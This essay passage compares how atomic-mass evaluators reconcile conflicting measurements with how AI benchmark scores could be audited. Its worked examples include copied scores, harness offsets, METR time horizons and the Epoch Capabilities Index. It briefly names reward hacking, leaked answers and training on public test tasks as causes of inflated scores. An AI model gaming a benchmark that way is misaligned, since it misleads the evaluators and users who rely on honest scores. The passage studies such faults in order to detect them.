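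In 23 of the 77 cases, the estimate differs from the measurement by less than the measurement's uncertainty, so the evaluators replaced an imprecise measurement with a more precise estimate that agrees with it. But they also replaced the measured energy released when iron-45 emits two protons, 1,154 ± 16 keV, with an estimate of 1,800 ± 200 keV, which is higher by about 40 times the measurement's uncertainty. Three publications reported 28 of the 77 replaced measurements. Each publication may have had an error that affected many nuclides, or the three may have covered the most exotic ones.

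The evaluators do not seem entirely consistent either. Five nuclides that emit single protons have decay energies 150 to 300 keV below the trend. The evaluators kept these measurements because a known effect, the Thomas-Ehrmann shift, probably explains the difference. Six two-proton decay energies, including that of iron-45, are also below the trend, and the evaluators replaced all six, although the same effect might lower those energies too.

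Evaluators also use trends to estimate masses that nobody has measured. In total, 1,008 of the 3,557 ground-state masses in AME2020 (28%) depend on estimates. The tables mark them with a # so that readers don't mistake them for measurements.

### How the evaluators' choices turned out

New data allowed the evaluators to check four of the 33 estimates in AME2016. The table compares the discarded measurements and the estimates with the values in AME2020, in keV.

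| Quantity | Error of the measurement | Its stated uncertainty | Error of the estimate | Its stated uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass of cobalt-70 | 394 | 298 | 105 | 298 |
| Decay energy of rubidium-101 | 947 | 110 | 277 | 200 |
| Mass of barium-150 | 1,630 | 346 | 10 | 298 |
| Decay energy of protactinium-220 | 125 | 50 | 54 | 50 |

The estimate was closer all four times, which would happen in one case out of 16 if estimates and measurements were equally good.

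Later measurements of tin-103 also supported the evaluators' judgement. AME2020 replaced a mass derived from a decay energy with an estimate 120 keV lower. *High-precision mass measurement of 103Sn restores smoothness of the mass surface* (Ireland, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports a Penning-trap mass 36 keV below the estimate and 156 keV below the discarded value, with an uncertainty of 3.7 keV. Ireland and colleagues suspect that the decay experiments may have missed weak branches of the decay. *Refining the nuclear mass surface with the mass of 103Sn* (Nies, Atanasov and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent measurement at CERN, 14 keV below the estimate with an uncertainty of 18 keV.

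The trend did worse for zirconium-80, which has 40 protons and 40 neutrons. Hamaker, Leistenschneider and colleagues (2021), in *Lightweight self-conjugate nucleus 80Zr*, found it to be 370 keV lighter than AME2020's estimate (or about 770 keV lighter, going by the estimate printed in AME2020's list of replaced values). They attribute the low mass to closed shells in a strongly deformed nucleus and to the extra binding of nuclei with equal numbers of protons and neutrons. The measurement that the evaluators had replaced was based on a single event and had an uncertainty of about 1,500 keV, yet it was off by only 389 keV. That accuracy was partly luck, but the case shows the weakness of estimating masses from trends. Huang and colleagues warn that their estimates will be wrong wherever there are unsuspected shell closures or regions of deformation.

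The evaluators had to choose between laboratories' results for the lightest nuclei. The data on hydrogen, deuterium, tritium and helium-3 available for AME2016 had a consistency factor of 3.4. The evaluators adopted the results from Florida State University and left out a set published in 2015, but they relied heavily on University of Washington data for hydrogen and deuterium. Florida State then repeated its comparison of helium-3 with HD⁺ and got the same result with twice the precision. Measurements at LIONTRAP, the trap in Mainz that Rau and colleagues used, gave masses for hydrogen and deuterium that differed from the AME2016 values by 3.4 and 2.2 standard deviations.

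For AME2020, the evaluators therefore dropped the Washington results on the lightest nuclei and gave the group a laboratory factor of 2.5, which raised the uncertainty of helium-4 from 63 to 158 trillionths of a u. This increase proved too small when Sasidharan and colleagues measured helium-4 in 2023 and found a value about 520 trillionths from the table's. The difference is 6.6 standard deviations with the old uncertainty and 3.2 with the new one. Even AME's largest factor, 4.0, would have left it at 2.0 standard deviations. Sasidharan's group called for a new measurement of helium-3 against carbon-12 to investigate the remaining conflicts. The Mainz results have also needed revision. *High-precision mass spectrometer for light ions* (2020) includes corrected masses for the proton and oxygen.

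The evaluators at first made the wrong choice for palladium-102. While preparing AME2012, they found that a Penning-trap result conflicted with a combination of neutron-capture and decay energies. They provisionally left out the trap result and asked for more measurements. Before AME2016 they learned privately of storage-ring results that supported the trap result, though with large uncertainties, so they reinstated it and rejected two decay energies instead. In 2019 a measurement with a second trap confirmed the first trap's result with about eight times the precision.

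AME2020 uses two conflicting results for cobalt-52 and calls for new studies. A storage ring in Lanzhou, China, and the JYFLTRAP trap gave masses 2.8 standard deviations apart. Both experiments separated the ground state from an isomer fairly well, and the evaluators found no likely mistake in either paper. The difference would exceed the threshold of 2.5 for widening an average's uncertainty, but the case is not in the list of worst averages. The two results probably enter the adjustment separately, because one is a mass and the other is a ratio to a reference nuclide.

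This is a good record overall, especially for the trends, but many of the cases come from the evaluators' own account. The record also leaves out any correct result that they rejected and nobody has measured again.

### Copied scores and the more favorable result

Developers usually launch a model with a table comparing it to competitors' models, and they copy many of the competitors' scores from other sources. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, from April 2026, describes the sources for one such table. For coding and agent benchmarks, Meta used the scores competitors had reported for their own models, and ran its own tests only where there were none. It took the results for two other benchmarks from the leaderboards of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

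If OpenAI publishes a score and Meta copies it, Meta's entry is a duplicate and there is still only one measurement. An evaluator who counts it twice gives it too much weight and makes the data look more consistent than they are. Mass evaluators avoid this by tracing each published mass to the original measurement. With benchmarks this is easy if a footnote gives the source. Without one, an exact match may be a copy or an independent result that happened to agree. Chance agreement is more likely on a small test, which has fewer possible scores.

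On other benchmarks, Meta reported either a competitor's self-reported score or Meta's own reproduction, whichever was more favorable to the competitor. This biases the reported scores upwards. If both scores are averages of four GPQA Diamond runs in equally good setups, each has a run-to-run uncertainty of about 1 point, and the higher one will be about 0.6 points too high on average.

Meta has a good reason for its rule, since it may not know how to get the best out of another company's model and acknowledges that its agent setup may not suit competitors' models. Taking the higher score protects competitors from a poor reproduction and makes any lead for Meta's own model more convincing. The higher score may also be the better estimate of a model's performance under strong elicitation. But an evaluator who wants to average the scores needs both. If a developer publishes only the higher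 one, the evaluator cannot see how far apart they were, and so cannot test them for consistency or correct for the selection.

Some of Meta's other decisions closely resemble the mass evaluators'. In a test of locating items on a screen, Meta suspected that xAI's Grok 4.2 was not using the coordinate system the test expected. It left out the score and explained why, much as AME's evaluators would with an F. Meta also repaired the tests for five problems in SWE-bench Verified. The tests for three of the problems had rejected even the reference solutions, and those for the other two did not run on Meta's computers. Five problems out of 500 can change a score by up to 1 point, so an evaluator should not treat results with and without the repairs as measurements of exactly the same quantity.

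### Rejecting a score because it is surprising

Benchmark evaluators could also draw a trend through the scores of successive models and reject a new score that is far above it. The best argument for this is that many known faults, such as leaked answers and reward hacking, produce surprisingly high scores. A model that jumps ahead on one benchmark but not on similar ones looks much like a single irregular mass among regular neighbors. The mass evaluators' estimates have also done well against the measurements they replaced.

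But those estimates work because nuclear masses vary smoothly for physical reasons, and because physicists know many of the places where they don't. A doubtful nuclide often has measured neighbors on several sides, whereas the newest AI model has only predecessors, so its expected score is always an extrapolation. No theory predicts when a new training method will cause a jump. An evaluator who trusted the trend on ARC-AGI-3 would have rejected GPT-6 Astra's 55-point gain in the Standard harness, even though ARC Prize had run the test itself.

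Rejecting surprising results also removes evidence against the trend. If an evaluator removes every large jump, progress will look smooth, and the next jump will seem even less believable. This would most affect the newest and most capable models, which readers most want to know about.

A surprising score therefore justifies reading the transcripts and repeating the test, but surprise is a poor reason to reject it. Repeating a benchmark test is also much easier than repeating a measurement in nuclear physics. The discarded decay measurement of tin-103 dates from 2005, and the first direct measurement of its mass came in 2023. A benchmark run may take only hours or days if the developer still offers the model. If nobody can repeat the test, the evaluator can publish the score with a warning. Replacing it with a value from the trend would give readers the evaluator's expectation instead of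 a measurement of what the model can do.

### Who could evaluate the scores

AME needs very few people. Kondev and Chakma's slides from October 2025 list totals of about 2.4 and 3.5 full-time positions for two periods, including work on NUBASE, a companion table of other nuclear properties. The evaluators check the masses that experimenters report rather than accepting them automatically. When they find an error, they write to the experimenters, who correct it privately or publish an erratum.

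A team of that size could not do the same for all benchmarks. AME takes in roughly 200 new data a year, whereas Reuel and colleagues' collection covers almost 50,000 pairs of models and benchmarks. The team would have to choose a few important benchmarks and publish much more often than AME, since a table published every few years would mostly describe obsolete models.

Access would be a bigger problem than staff. Physicists usually publish enough about their calibration and spectra for an evaluator to find mistakes. To find mistakes in an AI score, an evaluator would need the exact harness, the budget, the result for each question and at least a sample of transcripts. Often only the developer has these. Thorsten Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), writes that much of the information needed to understand frontier models' capabilities, including pre-release test results, is largely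 inaccessible outside the companies.

Outside testers face similar limits. They often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, likewise finds that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Major companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access, but that does not guarantee useful results, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

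Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Transcripts can reveal how a company's model works, and they can expose test questions, which would then be useless for later models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that outside testing has to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025). A score evaluator could perhaps inspect the records at the developer's offices and publish only the label and the reason for it. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator more than they do AME, whose input data are public.

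That makes independence important, and the mass evaluators are not completely independent of the laboratories they judge. Their institutes include the one in Lanzhou that runs the storage ring in the cobalt-52 dispute, and the Max Planck Institute for Nuclear Physics, where members of the LIONTRAP group work. There is no sign that this biased their decisions. They kept both cobalt results, and Florida State's measurements supported their preference for LIONTRAP. Anyone who suspects bias can restore the rejected data and repeat the adjustment.

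Far more money is at stake with AI scores than with atomic masses, and a developer could punish an unwelcome decision by withdrawing access. Developers are therefore unsuitable to evaluate their own scores. Epoch AI and ARC Prize are more independent, but they publish scores themselves and would have to judge their own results against other people's. A publicly funded institute could avoid both problems if it had a legal right to the records. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes a more modest role for governments, with national authorities certifying or accrediting outside evaluators.

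The evaluator could label the scores before calculating the average, and publish the average both with and without the rejected scores. Developers would have a reason to cooperate if the evaluator left out every score that lacked adequate records. At present, though, this rule would leave few agent benchmark scores to average, since none of the agent benchmark results in Reuel and colleagues' collection came with such records.

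## A worked reconciliation of scores published in September 2026

Four companies released AI models in the first week of September 2026, each with a table comparing the new model to its competitors. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Meta followed with Muse Spark 1.3 a day later, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out the same week. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables and found very different scores for the same models on two benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench. OSWorld 2.0 tests models on long tasks on a desktop computer, and AutomationBench tests them on business processes that span several web applications.

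| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

### Tracing the scores to their runs

Google's table also lists a score of 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. Marie reports that Google took this figure directly from Anthropic's announcement, so it is a duplicate.

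Meta's 68.3% is probably second-hand too. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists a run of Opus 5 by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's co-authors. In that run, Opus 5 met an average of 68.31% of each task's checkpoints (the partial score) and met every checkpoint on 31.43% of tasks (the strict score). Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives 68.3% and 31.4%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Snorkel got 62.72% and 27.34%, and Meta's table has 62.7% and 27.3%. These four matches leave little doubt that Meta copied Snorkel's results, so the conflict is between Anthropic and Snorkel.

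A single match would have been much weaker evidence, because unrelated scores can coincide. In the September tables, 75.4% is both Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0 and Muse Spark 1.3's score on the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Copies of the same score can also differ slightly. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work that the company Artificial Analysis runs itself, GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,711 points in Anthropic's table, according to Vellum, and 1,710 in Meta's. The ratings come from comparisons between models and can shift as new models arrive, so the two companies probably consulted the same leaderboard on different days. An evaluator who searched only for exact matches would miss this and count one measurement twice.

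For AutomationBench, Anthropic's table uses the leaderboard of Zapier, the automation company that created the benchmark. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models by their results on a private set of 657 tasks. The scores of 26.9% and 19.6% are consistent with that number, as they equal 177 and 129 successes out of 657. Anthropic's score of 17.05% for an older model, Fable 5, equals 112 out of 657, but no whole number of successes on the 600 tasks in Zapier's public set gives 17.05%.

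Meta does not state which tasks or harness it used. Its score of 50.3% for Opus 5 cannot come from a single run on the 657 tasks, because 330 successes would give 50.2% and 331 would give 50.4%. It could come from 302 successes on the 600 public tasks. But Muse Spark 1.3's score of 49.6% cannot come from a single run on 600 tasks, so Meta may have averaged several runs, at least for its own model. Meta still most likely used the public set, since Zapier keeps the other set private.

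### Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives 369 for the original OSWorld, and an evaluator could easily use that number by mistake. According to Epoch AI, the new tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints on average.

Neither laboratory's uncertainty is available for the partial score, but there is an upper limit. A score between 0 and 1 on each task cannot vary more than a pass-or-fail score with the same average, so the standard error is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/108}$. That gives 75.4 ± 4.1 for Anthropic and 68.3 ± 4.5 for Snorkel. The weighted mean is

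$$\frac{75.4/4.14^2 + 68.3/4.48^2}{1/4.14^2 + 1/4.48^2} = 72.1 \pm 3.0,$$

and the consistency factor is $7.1/\sqrt{4.14^2+4.48^2} \approx 1.16$. AME's rule would leave the uncertainty alone, while the Particle Data Group's would raise it to 3.5. With 369 tasks, the mean would have an uncertainty of only 1.6 points and the factor would be 2.15. The Particle Data Group's result would still be 3.5, because multiplying by the factor cancels the number of tasks.

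If the evaluator mistook Google's copy for a third measurement, the average would become 73.3 ± 2.5 and the factor would fall to 0.94, so neither rule would widen the uncertainty.

Even 1.16 makes the two scores look more consistent than they are, because both laboratories used much the same tasks. If the shared error from the choice of tasks makes up half the variance of a single run, as Wang found on other benchmarks, Anthropic's average of five runs has a run-to-run uncertainty of 1.3 points. Snorkel's number of runs is unknown, but if it was one, the uncertainty is 3.2 points. The scores then differ by 7.1 ± 3.4 points, or 2.1 standard errors. The strict scores, 39.6% at Anthropic and 31.4% at Snorkel, differ by 8.2 ± 3.5 points, or 2.3 standard errors. Both tests use the same runs, so they do not confirm each other, but either one would justify looking for a cause.

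The budget is unlikely to be the cause, because Anthropic and Snorkel both allowed 500 steps and used maximum reasoning effort. Budgets do matter a great deal on this benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows Anthropic's older model Opus 4.7 rising from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500.

The tools may have differed. Snorkel let the model send several actions at once, called batching, and Anthropic does not mention batching in its description of its run. Steel.dev lists runs by the benchmark's authors in which batching raised Opus 4.8's score from 49.3% to 54.8% but hardly changed Opus 4.7's. If only Snorkel used batching, it more likely raised Snorkel's score than lowered it. According to Tabbit, Google's table labels its OSWorld 2.0 row "Partial score with batch tool enabled", so a reader would assume that the copied 75.4% also came from a run with batching.

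An AI model's grading also determines 11.53% of the score, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. If two graders disagreed on a fifth of that part, always in the same direction, their totals would differ by about 2.3 points.

The task files are a better explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes using the authors' August release with later corrections, including fixes to the task setup and grading for problems Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had scored Opus 5 at 70.6% and Fable 5 at 66.1% with earlier files. With the corrected files, the two models scored 75.4% and 72.9%. Anthropic's earlier result for Opus 5 is only 2.3 points above Snorkel's, so if Snorkel used uncorrected tasks, the corrections would explain most of the conflict. Steel.dev does not list which release Snorkel used.

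In that case, 72.1% is an average over two versions of the test. An evaluator who wanted to measure performance on the corrected tasks would use Anthropic's 75.4% alone, with an uncertainty of about 3.2 points, including the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. This would still be Anthropic's result for its own model, based partly on its own grading fixes, which the benchmark's creators would need to check.

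### Model differences on OSWorld 2.0

Anthropic scored three models on the corrected tasks, but Snorkel appears to have tested only one of them, Opus 5. One shared model is too few to test the offset between the two setups. The other results on Steel.dev provide more links. OpenAI's launch table gives Opus 5 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on a subset of offline tasks. Anthropic's earlier table gives Opus 4.8 55.7%, which an evaluator can compare with the authors' 54.8%.

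| Lead of Opus 5 over | In one setup | In another | Mismatch (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.6 (Snorkel) | 4.5 (OpenAI's table) | 1.1 ± 6.4 |
| Fable 5 | 4.5 (Anthropic, earlier files) | 2.5 (Anthropic, corrected files) | 2.0 ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.9 (Anthropic, earlier files) | 13.5 (Snorkel and the authors) | 1.4 ± 5.1 |

Opus 5's score varies by 7.1 points across these setups, but its lead over each of the other models changes by 2 points or less, as expected if a setup mostly raises or lowers all models' scores together. The ten scores cover four models in four setups, so a fit with one offset per setup has three degrees of freedom. Chi-square is 0.6 and the consistency factor is 0.45. Chance would produce a factor this low about 11% of the time. Overstated errors are another likely explanation, since the calculation uses upper limits for the errors.

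The fit treats Snorkel's harness as the same as the authors' because both used batching, maximum effort and 500 steps. It also assumes five runs for each of Anthropic's scores, one for everyone else's, and 108 tasks throughout, though OpenAI's subset must be smaller. OpenAI simulated delays when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and Steel.dev attributes Opus 5's 70.2% to a run reproduced by the benchmark's authors, so the two models' scores may come from different setups. Fable 5 scored zero on any task where Anthropic's safety filters intervened. If the filters intervened less often in the later runs, that alone could have narrowed Opus 5's lead over Fable 5.

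### Averaging the AutomationBench scores

Opus 5's AutomationBench score is 26.9 ± 1.7 on the leaderboard, which has 657 tasks, and 50.3 ± 2.0 from Meta, assuming 600 tasks. The weighted mean is 36.7 ± 1.3, and the consistency factor is 8.7, far above AME's threshold of 2.5. Multiplying the mean's uncertainty by this factor gives 36.7 ± 11.5. Adding a between-laboratory variance instead gives 38.6 ± 11.7.

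These intervals are wide enough to make a reader cautious, but nobody observed performance at the average levels. Opus 5 completed about a quarter of the tasks in one setup and half in the other.

Averaging also hides the comparison between the models. Opus 5 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores average to 29.5 ± 13.1 with Birge's rule, and comparing the two models' averages as if they were independent puts Opus 5 ahead by 7 ± 17 points, which is no evidence of a lead.

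### Fitting an offset instead

The offset equation keeps the comparison. Let $x$ and $y$ be the levels of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the leaderboard, and let $b$ be the offset of Meta's setup. The four scores give

$$x = 26.9, \qquad y = 19.6, \qquad x+b = 50.3, \qquad y+b = 46.7.$$

Opus 5 gives an offset of 23.4 ± 2.7 points and Sol gives 27.1 ± 2.6. With three unknowns and four scores, there is one degree of freedom, which tests whether Opus 5 has the same lead in both setups. Its lead is 7.3 points on the leaderboard and 3.6 in Meta's table. The mismatch is

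$$(26.9-19.6)-(50.3-46.7) = 3.7 \pm 3.7,$$

so the consistency factor is 1.0. The adjusted offset is 25.3 ± 1.8 points, and Opus 5's adjusted lead is 5.8 ± 1.8.

This calculation treats the four errors as independent, although part of the error would cancel if the two models in each table tended to fail the same tasks. But *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) found that models often succeed on different tasks. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal scores, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. These results imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two models' task outcomes. If Opus 5 and Sol are similarly correlated, the uncertainty of the mismatch falls only from 3.7 to 3.3 points.

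Log-odds are a better scale for an offset this large. On that scale, Opus 5's lead is 0.41 on the leaderboard and 0.14 in Meta's table. The mismatch is 0.27 ± 0.18, or 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a larger one about 13% of the time. The agreement is worse than in percentage points because the same percentage-point lead is a larger difference in log-odds between 20% and 27% than near 50%. The offset corresponds to multiplying the odds of success by about 3.1.

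The scores are therefore consistent with a constant offset on either scale, but the test is weak. In percentage points, it would have rejected a constant offset at the 5% level only if Meta's table had shown Sol level with or ahead of Opus 5, or Opus 5 ahead by more than about 14.6 points. The test would probably not have detected a harness that favored one of the models by 5 points.

The result also depends on the assumption that Meta used different tasks. If it somehow used the same 657, the error from the choice of tasks would cancel out of the mismatch, leaving only run-to-run randomness, which Zapier says is typically within 1%. If that randomness were 1 point per score, the mismatch would be 3.7 ± 2.0, almost two standard errors, and the data would be close to ruling out a constant offset.

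The adjustment determines Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but not either model's absolute score, which depends on the setup chosen as the reference. The fit puts Opus 5 at 26.1 ± 1.5% with the leaderboard as the reference and at about 51.4% with Meta's setup. The leaderboard is the more sensible reference because Zapier publishes its conditions and keeps its tasks private, but this is a judgement about the tests, since both versions fit the scores equally well.

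### Why Meta's AutomationBench scores might be higher

The tools may explain part of the difference. On the leaderboard, a model has to use a keyword search to find the right connection to each application among about 500. Shepard and Salimans also tried a set of tools based on Zapier's internal ones, and a narrower set with only the tools a task needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% with the first set and 14.3% with the second. The score of Haiku 4.5, a small model, rose from 1.5% to 2.0% and 3.8%. These changes multiply the odds of success by between 1.3 and 2.6, less than the 3.1 needed to explain the whole difference. The 2.6 is very uncertain because Haiku 4.5 solved few tasks.

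Differences between the tasks could explain the rest. The private set was initially similar to the public one, but Zapier then made the private tasks harder in additional ways, so that models could not succeed by mastering a few familiar kinds of difficulty. EvalScope, an evaluation library that runs the public tasks, therefore calls scores on them "directional rather than leaderboard-identical".

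Models may also have seen the public tasks during training, especially as Zapier suggests using the benchmark as a training environment. If one developer trained on them and another did not, the offset would be larger for the first developer's models. This would look the same in the data as a harness that suits one model better. The public and private tasks also share a possible bias, since Zapier used earlier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to help write them. If a model scores higher on tasks that an earlier model from the same developer helped write, its advantage would appear in both tables, and the mismatch would not reveal it.

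Meta may also have used a different version of the benchmark or a different measure. The leaderboard counts a task only if every check passes, but the software also calculates the share of checks passed, for diagnosis. Meta's table shows partial and strict scores separately for OSWorld 2.0 but gives only one unlabelled number for AutomationBench.

A third model would make the offset easier to test. Fable 5.1 is a poor choice because its leaderboard score of 31.4% combines the work of two models. When Fable 5.1's safety filter refused a step, Opus 5 took over. Zapier reports that this happened on 260 of the 657 tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 would be better. Meta's table gives it 49.6%, and subtracting the offset in log-odds predicts a leaderboard score of about 24 ± 2%. A result near 15% would suggest that Meta's setup suits its own model unusually well, or that the model had trained on the public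 tasks.

### What an evaluator would request

Meta could resolve much of the AutomationBench conflict by naming the set of tasks, the version, the tools and the measure. An evaluator would also want the number of runs and the result on each task for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results on each task would show how strongly the two models' successes are correlated, so the evaluator would not have to use a correlation from two older models.

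If Meta did not answer, someone else could run both models on the 600 public tasks with the leaderboard's tools. At the $1.80 per task that Shepard and Salimans report for Opus 4.7, one run would cost about $1,100. A score near 50% for Opus 5 would suggest that the tasks caused the offset, while a score near 27% would suggest that Meta's harness or scoring did.

For OSWorld 2.0, the evaluator would ask Snorkel which task release it used, how many runs it made and whether it excluded any tasks or runs. Snorkel's strict score of 31.43% does not match a whole number of successes out of 108 tasks, since 34 successes would give 31.48%. Averaging fewer than 17 complete runs could not produce it either. Snorkel may have excluded some tasks or dropped failed runs, and either could raise or lower the score.

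Anthropic would need to supply its list of fixes and the results for each task with both sets of files. If Opus 5 gained only on the repaired tasks, the corrections would convincingly explain the increase from 70.6% to 75.4%. If it gained equally on the unchanged tasks, something else in Anthropic's setup must have changed. The most useful new measurement would be a run of Opus 5 in Snorkel's harness with Anthropic's corrected files, because it would separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks.

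## Other ways to reach a single figure

AI evaluators already produce single figures without the least-squares method used for atomic mass tables. Some run every model themselves in one setup. Others combine many benchmarks into an index or estimate how much scores vary between harnesses. These methods differ in what they estimate, how they treat the harness and what their error bars cover.

### Running every model in one setup

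An evaluator who runs all the models has no conflicting scores to reconcile. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such process. For each new model, METR's staff choose a harness using a small set of development tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, check the runs for reward hacking and fit a curve to the success rates. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

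Because METR chooses the harness separately for each model, its figure is closer to a score under strong elicitation than to one under a single reference harness. METR chooses the harness on different tasks from the ones it uses for scoring, which avoids the upward bias of picking the best of several scores. The error bars come from resampling the tasks and runs, so they cover the choice of tasks and run-to-run randomness but not the choice of harness.

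In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for seven models.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
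| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been near the frontier. A mass evaluator would want to convert the old estimates to the new scale, but a constant offset would not work. The geometric mean change was only −4%, but the changes for individual models ranged from −57% to +55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The re-estimation also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

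METR tested the effect of the software separately by running five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. But on the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so the earlier difference may have been due to chance or to particular tasks.

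The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) covers more kinds of work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They found that only two of these benchmarks had previously been run with the same harness on four or more of their models. HAL reports accuracy and cost for each combination of model and harness. For most benchmarks the team used a harness built for that benchmark, and on three they also tried a general-purpose one. The specialized harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where models reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

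A shared harness can also contain a fault that affects every model. The harness supplied with one customer-service benchmark included actual test examples in its instructions. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only by having an AI model search the logs, and they discarded the results.

### What a common harness costs some models

In HAL's tests on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Making either harness standard would put one company's models at a disadvantage.

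*MedicalHarness* found a more extreme case. It ran five open models in five harnesses, and one of its benchmarks had 24 hospital administration tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b completed 26% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code but none in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Google's Gemma 4 completed 10% in Claude Code and 11% in Codex. Choosing Codex as the standard harness instead of Claude Code would therefore move gpt-oss-120b from well ahead of Gemma to last place. gpt-oss-120b used about 0.1 million tokens per attempt in Codex, compared with 4.1 million in Claude Code, so its attempts in Codex probably ended or stalled early.

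Small features of the interface can have a large effect. Some harnesses save space by hiding their tools behind a search function. In one experiment, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a special command. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 tried to call the tools directly by name, and the harness rejected these calls in 95 of 96 attempts at a set of medical calculations. The model's score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens, so it would probably have scored lower under a tight token limit.

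### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a general capability from many benchmarks at once. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In log-odds the equation becomes

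$$\ln\frac{p_{mb}}{1-p_{mb}} = \alpha_b(C_m-D_b),$$

which resembles the equation for models and harnesses, with a benchmark in place of the harness and a slope added. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first fitted this equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a small penalty for extreme parameter values. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while reducing the slopes to match. They therefore fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit and fixes the scale by convention,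 setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Mass evaluators need to fix only the value for carbon-12, because their measurements already determine the size of the unit.

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different hosts or levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI does this to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities. Using the highest score suits an estimate of performance under strong elicitation, but it biases results upward in favor of models that people have tested many times.

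The equation has no term for the harness or the laboratory. This matters little if all the scores on a benchmark come from one harness that affects every model equally in log-odds, because the effect becomes part of the benchmark's difficulty. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they took from outside sources generally came from different harnesses. Suppose a developer's harness raises its model's score on one benchmark from 60% to 71%, or by 0.49 in log-odds. Based on that benchmark alone, the model would rate 2.3 ECI points higher if the benchmark's slope were 0.21, and 6.1 points higher if it were 0.08. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Including other benchmarks would reduce the error unless the developer's harness had raised those scores too.

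Epoch AI gives the index a 90% interval based on how far scores scatter around the fitted curves. It estimates this scatter separately for each benchmark, so differences between harnesses widen the interval where they look like noise, but an advantage that a model has on all its benchmarks does not. The fit also gives a score from one run the same precision as an average of 32 runs on the same benchmark.

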